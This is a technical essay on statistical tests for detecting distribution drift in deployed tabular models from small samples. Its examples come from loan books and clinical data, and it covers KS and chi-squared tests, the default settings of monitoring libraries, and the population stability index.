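# Detecting distribution drift in deployed tabular models from about a hundred observations

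## Kinds of drift, and what a statistical test can say about them

Distribution drift is a change over time in the data that a predictive model works on. It mainly concerns models that are trained once on past records and then used daily, such as those that banks use to score loan applications or hospitals use to estimate which patients will come back within a month. These models are often tabular, meaning that they take one row of a table as input, with a column for each feature (income, age, blood pressure), and predict one further column, the outcome. Training captures the relation between features and outcome in the old records. If that relation stops holding, the deployed model keeps applying it without producing an error message.

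To check for drift, an analyst compares a reference sample of n rows with a current sample of m rows. The reference sample represents normal conditions and usually consists of the training data, or of validation data held back to measure accuracy. The current sample consists of recent rows from deployment. The reference sample often has thousands of rows, but a small clinic or a specialist lender may gather only about a hundred new ones in a month, and waiting for more delays any alarm. Those hundred rows often lack outcomes as well, since a loan granted last week has had no time to default. Consumer-credit outcomes take 12 to 36 months to arrive, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026).

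### One loan book, three kinds of change

Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of cases that arrive. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a case with given features, which most models are trained to estimate. P(Y) is how common each outcome is overall, and P(X|Y) is the mix of features among cases with the same outcome.

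Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clinical examples of each: a hospital's patient demographics change (covariate shift), flu becomes more common in season (label shift), or new medical guidelines change what a given set of readings implies (concept drift).

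Suppose a lender records one feature, income, as either low or high. Half the applicants have low income and default at a rate of 10%. The other half have high income and default at 2%, so the overall default rate is 6%. Three different things might then happen.

| | Low-income share | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
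| Covariate shift | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 15% | 7% | 11% |
| Label shift | 52% | 19% | 4% | 12% |

In the label-shift row, the default rate doubles from 6% to 12%, while the share of low-income applicants stays fixed among defaulters and among those who repay. Of every 100 reference applicants, 6 default, and 5 of those 6 (83%) have low income. Of the 94 who repay, 45 (48%) have low income. After the shift, the low-income share of all applicants is 0.12 × 83% + 0.88 × 48%, or about 52%, up two percentage points from 50%.

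The same row shows that label shift and concept drift overlap. The default rate within each income group has also changed, from 10% to 19% and from 2% to 4%. Label shift multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, here about 2.1, so it changes P(Y|X) and is a form of concept drift by the definition above. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, avoid the overlap by classifying problems by the direction of causation. They use covariate shift only for problems where the features cause the outcome, with card fraud as their example, and label shift only for problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, doubt that this helps much, because real tables tend to mix both kinds of column and many learning algorithms use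 only the correlations. They seem right about loan books, where income plausibly affects default and default history probably affects other columns.

### What features alone cannot reveal

The concept-drift row shows pure concept drift, in which P(Y|X) changes but P(X), here the income mix, does not. If the distribution of the features has not changed, neither has the distribution of any statistic computed from them, so a test that uses only features will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would in a month without drift. More rows would not help, and neither would monitoring the model's scores, because the model computes them from the same features.

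Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans that the US lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov built the reference model from the 2008 loans, then reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, increasing the fraction in steps to 25% from 2013 onwards. Four monitors of features and scores gave identical readings with and without the reversals in all ten years. This was expected, because the reversals changed neither the features nor the scores. Solozobov presents the exercise as a check that no outcome data had leaked into the monitors.

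Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran a harsher version on ten datasets with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts on a new table without further training. They swapped the class labels around while keeping every feature value, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They scored their detector, which needs no outcomes, by the probability that it ranks a shifted batch above an unshifted one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On nine of the ten datasets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. It moved further on the tenth, a forest cover dataset, because chance differences in sampling had slightly changed the features.

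Detection of label shift varied more across datasets in the same experiment. The detector found it easily on seven datasets, with scores from 0.92 to 1.00. On two others, one about bank marketing and one about diabetes patients readmitted to hospital, it did no better than with no shift. Cases with different outcomes have very similar features in those two datasets, so changing the proportions of the outcomes barely affects P(X). Defaulters and repayers in the loan example also have similar features, though less so, and a feature test can detect label shift there only to the extent that their features differ.

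How serious the limit is depends partly on how an author defines concept drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(X) to stay fixed when the features cause the outcome, and Dolin and colleagues also hold it fixed. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "real" concept drift for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, and Webb and colleagues use the term for any change in the joint distribution, including covariate shift alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual sense. A vendor's claim that a monitor "detects concept drift without labels" can therefore be true if the term includes covariate shift, but is mathematically impossible if P(X) must stay fixed.

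Researchers also disagree about how often P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this was rare, while Lu and colleagues write that it happens in many real applications. If Lu and colleagues are right, feature tests will catch a fair amount of concept drift indirectly, through the change in features that comes with it. Oda (2026) provides some evidence for their view in *What Changed?*, which measured changes in both distributions at five documented change points in INSECTS, a benchmark stream recorded under controlled temperatures, and found that both had changed at every point. However, this is a single benchmark, and a temperature change is the kind of event that would alter both at once.

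Whether a change is concept drift or covariate shift also depends on which columns the table has. Suppose a fifth of the low-income applicants work in a troubled industry and default at 30%, while the rest default at 5%. The group's default rate is 10%, as before. If the industry's share of the group doubles to two fifths, the rate rises to 15%. For a lender whose table has no industry column, this is concept drift, and no test on the features can detect it. If the table does record industry, the same change is a covariate shift, which the lender can find by counting the applicants who work in that industry. Lu and colleagues mention hidden variables as a possible source of drift, so it can help to monitor columns that the model does not use.

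### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Abrupt drift happens at once. Gama and colleagues give the example of a plant replacing a sensor with one of different calibration, and Webb and colleagues give the example of a market crash. In gradual drift, the old and new conditions coexist for a while. For example, a reader of property news whose interest is shifting from houses to holiday homes will go back and forth between them before settling. Many authors separately list incremental drift, a slow change through intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as the seasons do.

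If the reference sample covers only the summer months, every winter will look like drift; a reference sample that spans a full year fixes this. During gradual drift, the hundred newest rows mix old and new conditions, which makes the change harder to detect. Webb and colleagues also describe "blip" drift, a brief departure such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday. The hundred newest rows could all come from one such blip.

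### Harmful and harmless change

A drift test looks for a difference between two samples, but the model's owner usually wants to know whether the model still performs well. Harmful shift is a change that lowers the deployed model's performance.

If the lender's model has learned the reference rates perfectly, it forecasts a 10% risk of default for low-income applicants and 2% for high-income ones. After the covariate shift, those forecasts are still right for every applicant, though the lender will lose more money because more of its applicants are risky. After the concept drift, the model forecasts 6 defaults per hundred loans, but 11 occur. After the label shift, it forecasts about 6, but 12 occur. The covariate shift moved the income mix by thirty points without making the forecasts worse. They became badly wrong after the label shift, which moved the mix by two points, and after the concept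 drift, which didn't move it.

Covariate shift can also do harm. If the training data held few low-income applicants, the model's estimates for them may be poor, and a shift towards them will expose the error. Whether a shift does harm depends on how accurate the model was in the region where the new cases fall, and you can't tell this from the features alone.

Nguyen and colleagues encountered this problem with real shifts. Seven of their datasets contained changes that did not hurt accuracy much, so a correct monitor would have raised no alarm. Their basic detector raised no alarm about half of the time on average, but it raised one every time on two of the seven, a credit-default table and the diabetes table. When they also required the model's own confidence to have dropped, the average rate of correctly raising no alarm rose to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80%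 to 77%. This condition depends on the model's confidence being trustworthy, however, and an overconfident model would suppress true alarms.

A false alarm of this sort can waste labels if it triggers retraining, because the benefit of retraining depends on the kind of drift. In Oda's experiment, retraining after each alarm under a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Where P(Y|X) had changed, retraining raised accuracy by as much as 26 points.

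Once outcomes are available, a test can check for harm directly. Dolin and colleagues set a tolerance, the largest drop in performance that a clinic would accept, and test whether the actual drop exceeds it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise treats a shift as harmful only when the model's expected loss rises too far above its nominal level. Both approaches need at least some outcomes, so the delay in observing them limits their use in credit and medicine.

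### Null hypothesis, error rates and sample size

Statisticians use a two-sample test to check whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. They start with the null hypothesis that the samples did, work out how the data would behave if it were true, and reject it if the actual data would then be too surprising.

The lender can do this with a simple count. Suppose the reference sample is so large that the 50% low-income share is as good as exact. Among 100 new applicants, chance alone will often give 47 or 54 with low income. A sensible rule is to raise an alarm at 39 or fewer, or at 61 or more. If nothing has changed, this rule gives an alarm 3.5% of the time. The lender had set out to allow at most 5%, and that chosen limit is the significance level, written α. (Counts come in whole numbers, so the rule cannot hit 5% exactly; alarms from 60 upwards and 40 downwards would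 give 5.7%.)

The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. The lender rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so it rejects at a count of 62 (p = 0.021) but not at a count of 58 (p = 0.13).

People often mistake the p-value for the probability that nothing has changed. That probability also depends on how often changes occur and on the test's power, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. If the low-income share has risen to 60%, the lender's rule detects the rise 46% of the time. Suppose such a rise happens in one month out of twenty. Then only about 41% of the alarms will point to a real change, even though each came with a p-value below 0.05, because months without a rise are so much more common. A month without an alarm lowers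 the probability that the share has risen only from 5% to about 3%.

In the loan example, the power of the test depends on the size of the change. A hundred rows are plenty to detect the covariate shift to an 80% share, which triggers the rule practically every time. The label shift, which doubles defaults, triggers it about 5% of the time, against 3.5% when nothing has changed. The lender would need roughly 4,300 applicants to detect the resulting two-point change in the share with 80% power. Under the pure concept drift, the alarm rate is 3.5% at this sample size and never rises above the false-alarm rate at larger ones. Even with 100 known outcomes, a rule that raises an alarm at 11 or more defaults, where 6 are normal, gives false alarms just under 4% of the time and catches a rise in the default rate to 11% only about 55% of the time.

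Statisticians compare changes in income with changes in age or blood pressure by expressing each as an effect size, in units that do not depend on the sample size. For a column's mean, the usual unit is the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual values. A yes-or-no column with 50% yeses has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 60% is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and a rise from 50% to 80% is an effect of 0.6.

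A hundred observations are too few to detect small shifts in a mean reliably. The mean of m independent values has a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual values. For m = 100 that is 0.1 standard deviations, so the sample mean lands more than 0.2 standard deviations from the true mean about one time in twenty by chance. A test at α = 0.05 therefore doesn't flag observed differences much smaller than 0.2. Its power is 17% against a true shift of 0.1 standard deviations, about 52% against 0.2, and 85% against 0.3. Detecting the 0.1 shift with 80% power would take about 785 rows. These figures treat the reference mean as exact, which is nearly true for a reference sample of 10,000 rows. With only 100 rows on each side, the standard error of the difference grows to 0.14 standard deviations, and the smallest shift the test detects with 80% power is about 0.4.

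Gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the low-income share is moving from 50% to 60% and only half of the hundred applicants come from the new conditions, the power of the lender's test falls from 46% to about 13%.

For these reasons, the absence of an alarm from a hundred rows is only weak evidence against small or moderate changes. Dolin and colleagues write the decision rule in a common form, rejecting the null hypothesis above a threshold and accepting it otherwise, but "accepting" is too strong a word at this sample size. For example, the lender's count of 58 fits a 50% share reasonably well and a 60% share better.

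Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 current rows and a much larger reference sample, the standard error is 0.01 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, which would matter to almost no one, triggers an alarm about 85% of the time. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in operation. A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the amount of data, so it should be read alongside an effect size before anyone acts on it.

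All of this arithmetic assumes independent observations, meaning that one row carries no information about the random error in another. Deployed data often violate this assumption. A patient may appear in the table five times, or one advertising campaign may bring in forty similar applicants. Suppose 100 blood-pressure readings come from 20 patients, five from each, and two readings from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean is then three times what the formula gives, so the 100 readings carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. A test at α = 0.05 that treats the readings as independent will give a false alarm about 26% of the time.

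## Testing one column at a time: the defaults in Evidently and Alibi Detect

The simplest way to monitor a table is to compare each column of the current sample with the same column of the reference sample. Evidently and Alibi Detect, two open-source Python libraries for monitoring models, both do this by default. Someone with thirty columns is unlikely to pick a test for each, so the defaults often determine what counts as drift.

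Evidently's default method depends on the column's type, its number of distinct values and the number of rows in the reference sample. With up to 1,000 reference rows, Evidently runs significance tests at the 5% level. With more, it measures a distance between the reference and new samples and raises an alarm if the distance is 0.1 or more. Evidently's *Customize Data Drift* lists the distances. Seldon's Alibi Detect runs the same two tests at every sample size, according to Seldon's *Mixed-type tabular data*.

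| Column | Evidently, up to 1,000 reference rows | Evidently, above 1,000 reference rows | Alibi Detect, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Wasserstein distance, in standard deviations | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
| Categorical | Chi-squared test | Jensen–Shannon distance | Chi-squared test |
| Binary | z-test for two proportions | Jensen–Shannon distance | Chi-squared test |

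At the smaller reference sizes, Evidently treats a numeric column with five or fewer distinct values, such as the number of dependants, as categorical. It also drops empty cells before testing, so a column that goes from 2% to 30% missing will pass if the remaining values look unchanged. The documentation recommends a separate test on the share of missing values. By default, Evidently declares drift in the whole table when half the columns have drifted. Alibi Detect instead applies a stricter threshold to each column to keep false alarms from multiplying when many columns are tested.

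### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks for the widest gap between two cumulative curves. A sample's cumulative curve gives, for every value x, the share of rows at or below x. Suppose five reference applicants earn 20, 28, 35, 41 and 60 thousand a year, and five current applicants earn 18, 22, 25, 33 and 45 thousand. One reference applicant in five earns 25 thousand or less, against three current applicants in five, so the gap at 25 thousand is 0.4. No other income gives a wider gap, and the KS statistic is therefore 0.4. In symbols, with F for the reference curve and G for the current one:

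D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

If both samples came from the same distribution, every way of dividing the ten incomes into two groups of five is equally likely. Of the 252 ways, 220 give a gap of 0.4 or more, so the p-value is 0.87. A gap of 0.8 would give p = 0.08. With five rows on each side, the test can reach the 5% level only if the two groups do not overlap at all.

D depends only on the order of the values, so replacing income by its logarithm would not change it. The same critical values therefore apply to any continuous column, whatever the shape of its distribution. If a column has many repeated values, such as a count of credit cards, the usual p-values are too large and the test raises fewer alarms than it should.

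For larger samples nobody needs to count arrangements. The p-value is close to 2·exp(−2λ²), where λ = D·√(nm/(n+m)), and this equals 0.05 when λ is about 1.36. The test therefore raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds

1.36 · √((n+m)/(nm))

The critical distance is 0.192 with 100 reference rows and 100 current ones, and 0.136 with 100 current rows and a very large reference. In the first case, D is always a multiple of 0.01, so the test flags drift only when D is at least 0.20, and its exact false-alarm rate is 3.6%.

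Applying the one-sample critical value of 0.136 to a comparison of 100 rows against 100 treats the reference sample as though it had no sampling error, and gives a false alarm about 28% of the time. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) reports the same kind of error for categorical columns: with five categories and equal samples, treating the reference as fixed raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31%. Alibi Detect avoids the error by running two-sample tests on every column. Evidently does so for numeric and binary columns, but its chi-squared test for categorical columns scales the reference counts to the size of the current sample and then treats them as exact. Comparing two windows of 100 rows on a five-category column will therefore give a false alarm about 31% of the time.

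*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists instability at small sample sizes among the weaknesses of the KS test, along with lower power than parametric tests, which assume a particular shape of distribution. At a hundred rows, the low power is the more serious problem. The p-value is exact for any sample size, so the false-alarm rate stays where it should be, but the test misses a lot of drift.

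### How small a shift a hundred rows can reveal

If the mean of a normally distributed column rises by 0.2 standard deviations and its spread stays the same, the two true cumulative curves are furthest apart halfway between the means, where the gap is only 0.08. That is well below both critical distances, 0.136 and 0.192. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations opens a gap of 0.197, barely above the 0.192 needed when comparing 100 rows with 100.

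The observed gap is often wider than the true one, because D is the maximum over the whole curve and chance widens the gap at some points. The KS test therefore detects the 0.2 shift more often than you would expect from comparing 0.08 with 0.136. By a large-sample approximation, it detects this shift about 38% of the time with 100 current rows and a very large reference. With 100 rows on each side, it detects the 0.2 shift a little under 20% of the time and the 0.5 shift roughly 80% of the time.

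A z-test on the mean is a useful benchmark here because no test can do much better at detecting a shift in the mean of a normal column. It raises an alarm when the two sample means differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. Its power against the 0.2 shift is 52% with a very large reference, as calculated earlier, and 29% with 100 rows on each side.

The number of rows needed follows from the same reasoning. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true shift must be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four samples in five land beyond it. Writing δ for the shift in standard deviations, this gives

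1/n + 1/m = δ² / 7.85

If the reference is very large, 1/n is negligible and m = 7.85/δ². Detecting a shift of 0.2 then takes about 200 current rows. If the reference and current samples are the same size, each needs about 390. The KS test needs roughly one and a half times as many rows as the z-test for the same power, so about 300 against a very large reference.

The same formula gives the value of a larger reference. The following figures are for 100 current rows and a normal column.

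| Reference rows | KS critical distance | Power of a z-test against a 0.2 shift | Smallest shift a z-test finds with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 29% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.167 | 37% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 48% | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.137 | 51% | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.136 | 52% | 0.28 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 reference rows raises the power from 29% to 48% and takes almost no extra work if the training data are still available. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only three points, because by then nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hundred current rows. With 1,000 reference rows, doubling the current sample to 200 rows raises the power from 48% to 73%.

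Likewise, if the reference has fewer than about 200 rows, no number of current rows will give 80% power against a 0.2 shift. This matters for a team that compares this month with last month instead of with the training data. Alibi Detect has an option that replaces the reference with the last N rows the detector has seen, and with N = 100 the top row of the table always applies. A moving reference also hides slow drift, since each month differs only a little from the one before.

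### Other tests for a numeric column

Evidently also offers the Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests, which usually have more power than KS against a shift in the mean. KS uses only the widest gap between the two cumulative curves. Cramér–von Mises adds up the squared gaps along the whole length, so it picks up a moderate difference that extends over many values. Anderson–Darling does the same but gives more weight to the tails, where the cumulative curves of any two samples are forced close together.

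The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the values together and checks whether the current ones tend to rank higher or lower. For a normal column it needs only about 5% more rows than the z-test, and outliers hardly affect it. It suits an analyst who expects values to move up or down, but it is nearly useless for detecting a change in spread alone. If a normal column's standard deviation doubles while its mean stays the same, half of the current values are still above the old median and half below, so Mann–Whitney raises an alarm little more often than it would with no change.

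The KS test responds only weakly to such a change. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal column creates a maximum gap of 0.16 between the cumulative distribution curves, and the test will often miss it with 100 rows in each sample, even though a change this large matters for most models. The Anderson–Darling test is better suited to changes in spread. None of these tests is best for every kind of change, and an analyst who runs all of them and reports the smallest p-value will raise the false-alarm rate above 5%. It is better to choose the test before looking at the data, based on which change would harm the model most.

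### Categorical columns and rare categories

The KS test needs ordered values, and many categorical columns have no natural order. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose applications come through a branch, website, phone or marketing call. For such columns, both libraries use the chi-squared test, which compares the count in each category with the count expected if the two samples had the same mix.

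Suppose the column is housing, and the lender has 1,000 reference applicants and 100 current ones.

| | Rent | Mortgage | Own outright | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (1,000) | 400 | 450 | 140 | 10 |
| Current (100) | 48 | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| Expected in current | 40.7 | 44.5 | 13.5 | 1.2 |

There are 448 renters among all 1,100 applicants. The current sample makes up one eleventh of the total, so if nothing has changed it should hold one eleventh of the renters, or 40.7. The two-sample version of the test, which Alibi Detect runs, does the same for every cell in both samples, and adds up

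(observed − expected)² / expected

over all eight cells. The sum here is 6.7. With four categories and no drift, the sum follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with 4 − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, and exceeds 7.8 one time in twenty. The p-value is 0.08, so there is no alarm.

Moving one applicant from "rent" to "other" changes the current counts to 47, 40, 9 and 4. The sum rises to 9.7 and p falls to 0.02, which raises an alarm. The four applicants in "other" account for about two thirds of the sum, because dividing by their very small expected count turns a difference of under three people into a large number. The chi-squared distribution is also a poor approximation when expected counts are this low. The documentation for SciPy, the Python library that Alibi Detect uses for the test, gives a common rule of thumb that each category should have a count of at least 5. With 100 current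 rows, every category should therefore hold at least about 5% of them.

Categories missing from the reference sample cause a worse problem. Seldon's source code for Alibi Detect counts every category that appears in either sample, so one current applicant with a new category adds exactly n/m to the sum. With 1,000 reference rows and 100 current ones, that is 10. If the new category is the column's fifth, the critical value is 9.5, so this one applicant raises an alarm even if the other 99 match the reference perfectly. With 10,000 reference rows, the applicant adds 100 to the sum.

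A new category may well be worth reporting to the data team, since it could be a typing error or a new product code that the model cannot handle. But it is a data-quality problem, and the tiny p-value greatly exaggerates the evidence that the population has changed. Columns with many rare values, such as occupation codes or small towns, will regularly produce such alarms without any drift. The usual remedy is to merge rare categories before testing, using only the reference data to decide which. Another is a permutation test, which needs no minimum count. It shuffles the labels "reference" and "current" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a sum at least as large as the real one.

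Extra categories also reduce power. If one of five equally common categories rises from 20% to 28% while the others fall to 18% each, the chi-squared effect size is 0.2, the same as for a rise from 50% to 60% in a yes-or-no column. Against a very large reference, a test on 100 rows detects the five-category shift about 31% of the time and the yes-or-no shift about half the time. For the same effect size, 80% power requires about 300 rows with five categories and about 390 with ten.

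For binary columns, the two libraries can give different results on the same data. Evidently's z-test for two proportions is equivalent to a two-sample chi-squared test on two categories without a continuity correction. Alibi Detect uses a SciPy function that applies this correction by default, shrinking each difference between observed and expected counts by 0.5 to account for counts being whole numbers. If 50 of 100 reference applicants had low income and 64 of 100 current ones do, Evidently's test gives p = 0.046 and Alibi Detect's gives p = 0.063, so only Evidently raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.05. Neither result is wrong, and which side of 0.05 a p-value falls on means little by itself.

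### A long reference and a short window

Evidently switches methods at 1,000 rows, counting only the reference data. A team with 5,000 training rows and only 100 new ones therefore gets the methods meant for large data. Those methods compare a distance with a fixed threshold of 0.1 and make no allowance for chance.

For a numeric column, Evidently computes the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which values must move to turn one sample into the other, and divides it by the column's standard deviation. The default threshold of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. When a normal column has not changed, sampling variation alone produces an average distance of roughly 0.135 between 100 current rows and just over 1,000 reference rows, so the default rule gives a false alarm about three times in four. With 1,000 reference rows, Evidently would run the KS test, which has a false-alarm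 rate of about 5%. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 reference rows therefore increases false alarms about fifteenfold.

Evidently's result for the whole table can be wrong in the same way. With ten unrelated normal columns and no drift, more than half the columns will usually exceed the threshold, and Evidently will report dataset drift more than 90% of the time.

The Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the proportions in each category, is inconsistent in a different way, because its false alarm rate at a fixed threshold rises with the number of categories. Ba shows that when nothing has changed and the reference is exact, 8m times the squared distance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. After adjusting for a reference of about 1,000 rows, the 0.1 threshold gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time for a binary column, about 12% for five equally common categories and about 61%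 for ten.

Evidently's *Which test is the best?* (2022), an experiment the vendor ran on methods in its own library, contains a hint of this problem. It found that the Wasserstein distance tended to overestimate drift in smaller samples and stabilized only above about 100,000 rows. The smallest sample had 1,000 rows on each side, so the experiment didn't cover samples of a hundred. Evidently does recommend the KS test for fewer than about 1,000 observations, which fits the calculations above.

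Evidently lets users set the method for each column type, and anyone with a small current sample and more than 1,000 reference rows should use the KS test for numeric columns and the chi-squared test for categorical ones. Evidently's chi-squared test treats the reference counts as exact, but with 100 current rows and a reference of that size, this raises the false-alarm rate for five categories to about 7% at most. Evidently's 0.1 threshold becomes reasonable for a normally distributed column at about 450 current rows, where the false-alarm rate is near 5% if the reference is very large. Alibi Detect's defaults need no change at a hundred rows because they test every column at the 5% level or stricter.

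### Significant and unimportant

Evidently's defaults for more than 1,000 rows are meant to avoid flagging trivial differences, which can become statistically significant in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank scorecard whose development sample of 100,000 customers was 50% male and whose later sample of 100,000 is 50.5% male. Their KS test gives p = 0.15%, and they conclude that one must reject stability at any reasonable significance level, although most practitioners would see no meaningful change. They add that large samples are routine, since a typical South African bank can score more than 10,000 applicants a month for a new product, and a provisions department may rescore millions of customers every month.

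Their p-value treats the 50% in the development sample as exact. The development sample also has 100,000 customers, and allowing for its sampling error gives p = 2.5%. The change is still significant at the 5% level, but no longer at 1%. Their argument still holds, because larger samples could make the p-value arbitrarily small while the difference stayed at half a percentage point.

Evidently's own experiment shows the same pattern across a range of sample sizes. The company took three columns from public datasets, raised every value by 0.5% of the column's mean, and compared equal samples of 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, a hundred times at each size. Above about 100,000 rows, the KS test flagged even this tiny change. The results are hard to transfer to other data, however, because 0.5% of the mean is a different effect size in each column. If the mean is 50, for example, the shift is 0.025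 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 10, but only 0.005 when it is 50.

The best evidence from a working system is in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022), which Solozobov cites. The team monitored three IBM models that forecast sales of individual products at individual shops, and compared features and forecasts from March 2022 with the training data. Actual sales arrive within a week, so they could also check the forecasts. Every KS test was highly significant, but forecast accuracy was stable for all three models.

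At 332,000 rows in each sample, a gap of 0.0033 is enough for significance at the 5% level. On one day the gap for the forecasts was 0.065, nearly twenty times the critical distance, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. With 100 current rows, a gap of that size would not be significant, because the critical distance is at least 0.136. For a normal column, the gap corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the change was modest but not tiny. It did no visible harm, but that depended on these particular models.

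The study is weaker as evidence that drift tests cannot give early warning. Eck and colleagues could follow one model for a little over three weeks and the other two for only about a week each. They acknowledge that accuracy never fell in that time, so there was no drop for the tests to detect early. Their narrower finding, that statistical significance alone is a poor reason for an alarm at this scale, is convincing.

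One response is to ignore p-values and set a threshold on the size of the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average effect size across categories, with 0.1 as the level that matters in practice. The change from 50% to 50.5% male has an effect size of 0.01, so their rule doesn't flag it. At a hundred rows, though, the rule fails in the same way as Evidently's distances. A sample of that size from a population that is still exactly 50% male exceeds 0.1 about 27% of the time.

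Some monitors therefore combine the two criteria. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in shipping data, flags a numeric column if its population stability index, a measure of shift size used by banks, is at least 0.25, or if the index is between 0.1 and 0.25 and the KS test gives p < 0.05. The second condition is sensible at any sample size because it requires a change to be both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance, but the first has no safeguard against chance.

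A confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, gives an analyst both pieces of information. The bank's interval for the current share of men is 50.2% to 50.8%, so a manager who cares only about changes of five points or more can rule them out. The lender has 58 low-income applicants in 100, compared with a normal share of 50%. Its interval is about 48% to 68%, which includes both no change and a rise of 18 points.

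## The population stability index in credit scoring

Banks have their own drift measure, the population stability index (PSI), which they use mainly to monitor scorecards. A scorecard is a model, usually a logistic regression, that estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The bank divides each attribute, such as age or income, into groups and assigns each group a number of points. An applicant's points add up to a score, which the model converts into a probability of default. According to *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards* (du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022), a scorecard commonly has five to fifteen attributes and a development sample of 1,000 to 100,000 customers. Scorecards are slow and expensive to build, so banks like to use them for a long time.

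Default usually means missing three payments within twelve months, so a bank has to wait a year to check a scorecard's estimates. In the meantime, it can compare the mix of current applicants with that in the development data. Regulators expect this comparison, and *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) cites guidance from the European Central Bank, the US Federal Reserve and the South African Reserve Bank.

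Like other tests of features or scores, the PSI cannot detect pure concept drift. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives the example of an economic downturn that makes customers with the same score riskier.

### The formula and Lewis's thresholds

To compute the PSI, an analyst divides the scores, or the values of one attribute, into bins. Write q_j for bin j's share of the reference sample and P_j for its share of the current sample. Then

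PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) · ln(P_j / q_j)

Suppose each of five score bands held a fifth of the reference sample, and a lender now has 100 new applicants.

| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(P/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.009 |
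| Highest | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |

The PSI is the sum of the last column, 0.126. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no contribution is negative and changes in different bins cannot cancel.

The usual thresholds come from E. M. Lewis's 1994 textbook, *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change that calls for investigation, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change that may require the bank to rebuild the model. The lender's 0.126 is therefore a small change. Lewis did not derive these numbers from a statistical test. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that banks apply them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

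The thresholds are reasonable as measures of how far a score has shifted. If a normally distributed score moves by δ standard deviations, its PSI with fine bins is about δ², so 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations and 0.25 to a shift of 0.5. But a PSI from a small sample also includes a good deal of sampling noise.

### What chance alone produces

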